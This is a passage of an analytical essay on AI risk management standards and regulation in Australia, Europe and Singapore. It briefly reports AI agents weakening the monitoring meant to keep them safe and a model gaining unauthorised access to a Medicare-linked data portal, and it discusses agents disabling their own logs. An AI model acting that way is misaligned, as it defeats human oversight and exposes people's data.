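A review like this can show which measures people have proposed and which companies say they use them, but not whether the measures work. Much of the evidence on use comes from companies' own websites. Lu and colleagues wrote that they still planned to test the catalogue's effectiveness in industrial projects. Their search also ended four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

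In a later paper, which Jacquet did not co-author, Lu, Luo and colleagues applied the catalogue, which by then had 63 patterns, to a financial-services chatbot. They matched patterns to the risks at each stage of development and identified two new patterns. This showed that the catalogue could help a team think through a project, but they did not measure whether using it led the chatbot to make fewer mistakes or treat customers better.

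### The New South Wales framework

The New South Wales government introduced its AI Assurance Framework in 2022. Government agencies use it to assess the benefits and possible harms of their own AI projects against the state's principles on community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency and accountability. Riskier projects go to a committee of experts. Lu and colleagues reported that the state was making the framework mandatory for all agencies that develop AI systems.

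Jacquet, who sits on the state's AI assessment committee, says it works well because its members from government, academia and industry can settle their differences together instead of sending the government conflicting advice. The best evidence for this would be projects that the committee changed or stopped, but she has not described any.

An agency that assesses its own project has a reason to judge it generously. The *Pattern Catalogue* warns that ethical risk assessments are often one-off exercises that depend on subjective judgements. An expert committee can correct some of these problems at the start, but the agency still has to monitor the system once the public is using it.

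### Commonwealth Bank and Amazon Web Services

Jacquet says she helped with two recent corporate documents, including Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025), released in February 2026. In the report, the bank says it collaborated with the chair of Australia's AI standards committee, but it does not name her or describe her contribution. In the bank's *CommBank releases Australian-first report outlining how it is adopting AI* (2026), chief executive Matt Comyn said the aim was to share what the bank had learned.

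The bank's approach closely resembles Jacquet's method. The bank manages AI within its existing risk framework, and its board sets a risk appetite every year. Each AI system should have a named employee accountable for it. Someone other than the developer must review a model before release, and staff must find the root cause of every incident. Safety measures may include a way to shut down a model or switch to a fallback.

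Commonwealth Bank also says that a model for online and phone card payments made fraud alerts over 14 per cent more accurate on average and cut potential losses by about $29 million in 2025. The results are encouraging, but the bank chose which to publish, and it describes its handling of AI incidents only in general terms. It has at least two specialist committees for models and AI, as well as the risk committees in its business units. Outsiders can't judge whether it has avoided committee lock without knowing how long approvals take.

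Not long before the report, the bank had reversed a decision to lay off employees after introducing a voice bot, according to HCAMag's *CBA*. A company with a sensible process on paper can still misjudge how a system will affect its staff.

The other document was AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025), a guide for teams that build AI systems. Its introduction does not name Jacquet, so her own account is the main evidence of her part in it. The guide has eight focus areas that follow the development of a system, each with questions and suggested practices. In one example, a team building a tool that writes apartment advertisements should ask whether the text is equally welcoming to every group of buyers, and whether it invents features or leaks details about past occupants.

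AWS designed the guide for specific use cases, not for general-purpose models. It tells readers to treat the contents as considerations, not as requirements or a compliance checklist. This flexibility suits builders, but it means a customer learns little when a supplier says it "uses the Lens". AWS also sells the services that many of these builders will use.

### Old risks and new ones

Jacquet told Hamer that AI amplifies existing risks and adds new sources of them, but does not create new risks. She gave the example of security. Companies used to protect their data, and now they also have to protect the model, which can be stolen too.

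FMSB similarly argues that the risk comes from the scope and complexity of the task, not from the AI technique. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl disagree, writing in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective* that the wide use of AI in trading could bring "new and unprecedented risks".

The disagreement is partly about words, since almost any harm counts as old if it is described broadly enough. Algorithmic collusion, which *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2021) lists among the prominent sources of risk, is a good test. Suppose two shops' pricing algorithms separately learn that neither gains from cutting prices. Customers pay too much, which is an old problem, but a compliance officer who looks for secret emails between the shops will find none, because nobody made an agreement.

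The main practical question is whether the old controls still work. Jacquet's claim is a good reason to start with an existing list of risks, but she does not say that a company's existing controls are enough, and it would be dangerous for a company to read her that way.

Her method faces a harder test when an AI system can interfere with the controls on it. A fraud model may perform badly, but it does not disable the alerts sent to analysts. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its AI agents had in some cases weakened the monitoring meant to keep them safe.

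Nick Leeson, the trader whose losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, could hide them partly because he also ran the office that settled his trades. Banks learned to separate trading from settlement. Companies can apply the same principle by denying an AI agent permission to change its own logs and alarms, although a capable agent may find a way around the restriction that nobody anticipated.

Jacquet said in early 2026 that she was "not a believer in AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. That doubt may help explain her confidence that companies need only small adaptations as the technology changes. But an AI agent can get around a control without being generally intelligent, so companies should prepare for this whether or not they share her doubt.

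Jacquet takes frontier models, the most capable AI systems, seriously. She sees a conflict between the researchers who study their dangers and the people who manage risk in companies, and she wants the two groups to work more closely. Her example is research on stopping models from producing child sexual abuse material, which risk managers need to understand before those models reach their organisations. She says some international forums have started this work, but she has not set out how it should happen. One way would be for researchers who discover that agents can disable their logs to publish their test. A bank could then run it before each new release, alongside its checks on fraud detection.

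## How standards relate to law in Australia and abroad

A bank that follows Jacquet's method still has to obey the law in every country where it operates, and those laws differ. She argued on Technology and Security that standards can make these differences manageable. AI changes faster than parliaments can amend statutes, so detailed laws soon go out of date, while laws that state only principles last longer but leave companies unsure how to apply them. Standards can supply the missing detail, and committees can revise them without going back to parliament. Countries can then keep their own laws and still share the same controls.

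### Speed, detail and vagueness

Jacquet is right that amending a statute is hard, but parliaments can act quickly when they want to. In his July 2026 speech *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese recalled announcing a social media ban for under-16s in September 2024. Parliament passed it that November. The international standard on AI terminology took about three years to get from working draft to publication. Much of the law also doesn't need to keep up with technology. A bank that refuses loans to women because they are women breaks discrimination law whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. The speed of change is therefore a poor reason to do without statutes, though it is a good reason to keep technical detail out of them.

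Her best example of a rule that becomes outdated is a law that defines frontier models by a number, because the technology will advance past it. The European Union's AI Act does this by presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. But the European Commission can change that number without a new Act, which partly solves the problem. Some prescriptive rules also last well, such as the European kill-switch requirement for trading firms, in force since 2018.

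Jacquet criticises principles because, when she worked in privacy, she found them very difficult to adopt "because you didn't know where to go". But a vague duty, such as treating customers fairly, can cover a practice that nobody foresaw, and courts and regulators gradually settle what it means. Jacquet says financial regulators gave firms directions and updated them as technology matured, so the detail need not come from a standards committee. ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves some vagueness, since a bank must still decide how many wrongly refused loans are too many.

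The claim that committees can easily revise standards is strongest when the standards are voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *The need for and pathways to AI regulatory and technical interoperability* includes a proposal that governments cite ISO/IEC 42001 in their own regulations. Under Australia's Legislation Act, a regulation that cites such a document normally adopts only the version that exists at the time, unless Parliament has allowed later versions to apply automatically. That fixed version can go out of date, as a statute can. If later versions apply automatically, an unelected international committee can change what the law requires of Australian companies.

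Insurance might encourage companies to follow standards even where no law requires them to. Jacquet said that insurers had not yet offered specific cover for AI, but that some were studying which frameworks help to manage its risks. She suggested that companies with good controls might then find it easier to get cover. That would depend on insurers finding that the controls reduce claims.

### A bridge between Australia and Singapore

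Jacquet wants countries with different laws to agree on the key controls. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) call this regulatory interoperability, meaning intentional overlap and consistency between rules, for instance when several countries build the same standard into their regulations. They argue that it would ease trade, help new companies enter markets and discourage firms from seeking out the weakest regulator. Google's charitable arm funded their report, and its advisers included two Microsoft standards specialists, one of them the project editor of ISO/IEC 42001.

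Jacquet cites the adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 in Australia and Singapore as an example of a bridge. Standards Australia adopted it on 16 February 2024. Singapore launched its version, SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024, on 17 February 2025, according to the Singapore University of Technology and Design's notice *Launch of Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). Jacquet says the launch was at a joint session of the two countries.

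A Sydney company that sells recruitment software in Australia and Singapore can manage its AI the same way in both countries. It can keep one list of its AI systems, assess their risks once and use the same logs and audit for all its customers. From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act requires the organisations it covers to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in certain automated decisions. The list will help the company write that explanation and answer a Singaporean customer's questions, even though Singapore has different privacy law. The company still needs legal advice in both countries.

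Jacquet said that Australia was "the first one that adopted" the standard. Australia adopted it a year before Singapore, but was probably not first in the world, because BSI appears to have released a British edition, BS ISO/IEC 42001, in January 2024. Standards Australia described the standard itself, not Australia's adoption of it, as the first of its kind globally. The company in Sydney benefits from a common text regardless of who adopted it first.

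Whether Australia and Singapore accept each other's certificates matters more. The Singapore Accreditation Council opened applications from certification bodies on the day of the Singapore launch (*Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025). It assessed them partly against the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 because the finished standard for auditors was not yet out. The announcement did not mention Australia. The two countries so far share a standard and a way of checking compliance with it, but there is no sign that their governments have since agreed to accept each other's AI certificates as proof of legal compliance. Private buyers may accept them anyway. Accreditation bodies have long had general arrangements for treating one another's work as equivalent, but those arrangements do not bind a privacy regulator.

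A harder problem would remain even with full recognition, because laws also differ on which uses of AI are acceptable, not just on how to manage them. The EU bans software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Sydney company could be unable to sell such a product there even if it carefully assessed, tested and monitored the product and held a certificate that buyers everywhere recognised.

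Standards can also multiply, as laws do. Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and say that firms are unsure which to follow. A standard is useful as a bridge between countries only if most of them choose it, which is a good argument for concentrating on a few, such as ISO/IEC 42001.

### Harmonised standards in Europe

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. The Act states what providers must achieve and relies on standards for the technical detail, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

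Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, explain that Europe has long used harmonised standards and the CE mark, the conformity mark on products such as toys, to manage product safety. A provider may prove compliance without the standards, but it must then make the whole case itself, so most companies will want to use them.

Jacquet gives Europe credit for combining a framework of principles with standards that provide guidance. She calls this arrangement imperfect but open to change, and it is close to what she recommends.

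An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not satisfy the Act's duty on quality management. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for design and testing, a plan for monitoring the system after sale and a way to report serious incidents to the authorities. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 management system will already have done some of this work. But it may have left the high-risk product out of that system's scope, and the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights regardless of which risks the company is willing to accept. European committees therefore began writing a separate quality management standard for the Act, prEN 18286.

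The Commission had asked for the European standards by the end of April 2025, but the committees missed that date. According to The European Files, they then aimed to finish before August 2026, when the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. The European Files also reported that some topics, such as trustworthiness, lacked maturity or scientific consensus. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) warned that companies would have about six months to apply the standards but needed at least twelve.

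The EU postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the standards were not ready. This complicates Jacquet's argument, which relies on standards being easier to produce and revise than law. In Europe, legislators finished the law first and then had to wait for committees to write the standards. Later revisions may go faster because the committees will have a text to work from, but people whom the Act was meant to protect in 2026 will wait at least 16 months longer.

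Jacquet mainly criticises the AI Act for applying across all sectors, which she calls horizontal regulation. She says this makes it very difficult to implement where other legislation already exists. A company that sells diagnostic software to hospitals may have to comply with the Act, medical device law, data protection law and cybersecurity rules, and prove similar things to different authorities. The OECD paper also lists double regulation among the problems companies face.

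The best reason for a horizontal law is that AI crosses sectors. The same language model may summarise medical notes, answer a bank's customers and mark school essays. If each regulator looks only at its own sector, nobody might be responsible for a fault in the model that affects all three. Jacquet herself gave some evidence for this when she said that AI affects every regulator, and that teaching regulators quickly about algorithmic trading was one of the hardest parts of managing it.

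ISO/IEC 42001 is also horizontal, since a hospital and a bank can both use it. Jacquet's objection therefore makes most sense as one about overlapping legal duties. A legislature could address much of it by letting companies use the same evidence to show compliance with several laws.

### Australian policy since 2024

In Australia, the word "standard" now refers to voluntary documents from a standards body, voluntary advice from the government and planned legal duties. The main measures are:

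| Date | Measure | Who is behind it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | AS ISO/IEC 42001 | Standards Australia | Voluntary |
| September 2024 | Voluntary AI Safety Standard | Federal government | Voluntary |
| September 2024 | Ten mandatory guardrails | Federal government | Proposed, never enacted |
| October 2025 | Guidance for AI Adoption | Federal government | Voluntary |
| July 2026 | Australian Standards for AI | Federal government | Mandatory if Parliament passes them; bill due in early 2027 |
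| November 2026 | Safeguards for frontier AI companies | Federal government | Mandatory if Parliament passes them |

Jacquet was involved early in this work. In *New artificial intelligence expert group*, industry minister Ed Husic (2024) named her as one of twelve people who would advise his department on transparency, testing and accountability, including options for guardrails in high-risk settings. The group first met on 2 February 2024, and its term ran until 30 June. Jacquet later said that bringing the experts together had worked well, but she did not say which guardrails she had supported, so it would be wrong to treat the government's later proposals as hers.

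In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) opened a four-week consultation on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The ten guardrails would have required organisations to:

1. make someone accountable and plan for compliance;
2. manage risks;
3. protect their systems and govern their data;
4. test models and monitor them in use;
5. keep meaningful human control;
6. tell people when they are dealing with AI;
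7. let affected people challenge its use or results;
8. share information along the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. carry out conformity assessments, which are checks that they meet the other guardrails.

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the government published at the same time, has nearly identical versions of the first nine guardrails. Its tenth covers consulting the people an organisation's AI affects, rather than conformity assessment. The government designed the voluntary standard to align with AS ISO/IEC 42001 and with the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system would have found much of it familiar. The voluntary and international standards differed most on how people can challenge decisions. The international standard has a control that lets outsiders report harm, but this does not give a rejected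 job applicant a way to contest the result.

This is the best Australian example of the arrangement that Jacquet describes. Companies that adopted voluntary practices based on an international text would have been largely ready for similar legal duties, but those duties did not become law. In the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), a Senate committee recommended dedicated, economy-wide legislation for high-risk AI that explicitly covered general-purpose models. By the time the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, it had already taken a different course.

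The Guidance for AI Adoption of October 2025 reduced the voluntary standard's ten guardrails to six practices. The National AI Plan followed in December and favoured voluntary guidance and targeted changes to existing laws, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, left existing regulators in charge and promised them advice from a new AI Safety Institute. This approach fitted Jacquet's view that AI rules should build on existing law, but it also let companies ignore the guidance where no existing law applied.

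In July 2026 Albanese changed direction. He set up an Office of AI in his own department and announced "Australian Standards for AI", which he described as "clear, consistent and mandatory". These are government rules, not written by Standards Australia and unrelated to its catalogue of Australian Standards, which includes AS ISO/IEC 42001. In a media release from the same day, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton said the rules would cover large data centres and AI training.

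The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Getting it right* (2026), a September consultation paper, proposed requirements on energy, water, local communities and skills, along with conditions for companies that train AI in Australia. The rules would apply to data centres of 30 megawatts or more, and companies training large models would have to report certain incidents, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). Certification to AS ISO/IEC 42001 would not show that a data centre had paid for its own electricity supply.

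Most of these rules concern buildings and power. Lowy Institute's *The prime minister has opened the right AI debate* includes the criticism that the standards must also cover AI systems themselves, particularly in government decisions, workplaces, health and justice. The government partly addressed this on 10 November. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that frontier AI companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and use, and quickly notify the government of incidents. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The government had ordered a review in September, after OpenAI reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system.

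A parliamentary committee also backed an AI safety regulator that month, among more than 40 recommendations. None of them is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

Under the November plan, outsiders would examine the models themselves, which goes beyond anything a management-system certificate can provide. The plan is compatible with Jacquet's view that standards should support law. Independent evaluators will need agreed methods, and SC 42 could help write them. But the government acted after a serious incident, when the voluntary standard had been available for almost three years. Voluntary adoption is a weak safeguard against failures at the few companies that could do the most damage.

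### Who gets to decide

Critics of standards bodies worry that technical committees will settle political questions. The AI Act extends a method that Europe developed for product safety to fundamental rights, where technical experts have no special authority. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. Software that selects exactly the qualified people makes no errors for either group, but it selects more men. Software that selects 40 of each gives men and women the same selection rate, but it must reject at least ten qualified men and accept at least ten unqualified women. A committee can explain how to calculate error rates and selection rates, but choosing which to equalise is a decision about fairness, and voters cannot remove the committee if it chooses badly.

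Europe has some protection against this because the Commission decides whether to cite a standard, and a member state or the European Parliament can object to one. A purely voluntary international standard has no similar check. Nobody has to follow it, but the lack of a check becomes a problem when buyers, insurers or regulators make the standard hard to refuse.

Large companies also have more influence over the text. The OECD paper found that participation and influence in standards committees are unbalanced, and that companies following harmonised standards face significant yearly costs. AWS and Microsoft could afford to help sponsor SC 42's Sydney plenary, while a small firm or a tenants' group can rarely pay someone to attend meetings for years. According to The European Files, the European committee on AI standards set up a group on inclusiveness, which publishes a free newsletter with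 support from the European Trade Union Confederation. This helps people follow the committee's work, but they still need time and money to influence it.

ISO, IEC and national bodies usually sell their standards, and the income helps to pay for their work. This is tolerable for voluntary business documents, but much harder to defend when a standard is used to help decide whether a company has obeyed the law. A job applicant rejected by software, for example, should not have to pay to find out what the law required of that software. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the ones at issue in the case.

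Jacquet comes closest to answering critics of standards bodies when she says that government, academia and industry must all take part. She was explaining how governments can get good advice, but the point also applies to standards bodies. People who have to run a system often notice that a rule will not work, and academics can challenge a company's convenient assumptions. Her experience on the New South Wales assessment committee makes this believable.

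The federal AI Expert Group was less balanced than her formula suggests. Eight of its twelve members were professors, and Husic listed nobody as representing a large company, a trade union or a consumer group. A House of Representatives committee later recommended more industry members, according to *Inquiry into the Digital Transformation of the Workplace*, a summary from the Australian Finance Industry Association. Adding them would have fitted Jacquet's formula better, but the formula leaves out the workers, patients and borrowers whom AI systems affect. Government officials may speak for them, though officials also buy and use AI.

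Her reply is therefore a good answer to the worry that standards will be impractical or one-sided, but a poor one to the worry about democratic control, because adding more experts to a committee does not give it the right to decide how much discrimination or error the public should accept. Parliament could set those limits in law, then ask SC 42 or Standards Australia how to test whether a system stays within them. The recruitment company would still get the detailed, revisable guidance Jacquet wants, and a rejected applicant could read the rule for free and vote against the people who made it.
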